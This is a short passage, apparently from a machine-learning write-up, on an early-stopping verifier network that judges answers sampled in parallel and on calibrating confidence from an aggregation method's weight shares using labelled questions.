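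A second version of the network judges intermediate answers while the base model is still writing all N solutions in parallel. As soon as one answer's estimated probability passes a threshold, the method stops and returns that answer. This version matched the best accuracy of the other verifiers in less than half the time. The network takes about 0.006 seconds to judge 16 answers, while a language model that compares the solutions in writing takes about 130 seconds.

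The network needs access to the base model's internal states. Someone without that access could calibrate a simpler signal, such as the share of the weight that MoB gives to the answer it returns. They would run the whole procedure on labelled questions with the same N and m, group the results by that share, and record how often the returned answer is correct in each group. If 70% of the answers with shares between 50% and 60% are correct, 70% is a reasonable confidence for a new answer in that range, as long as the new question is similar to the labelled ones.
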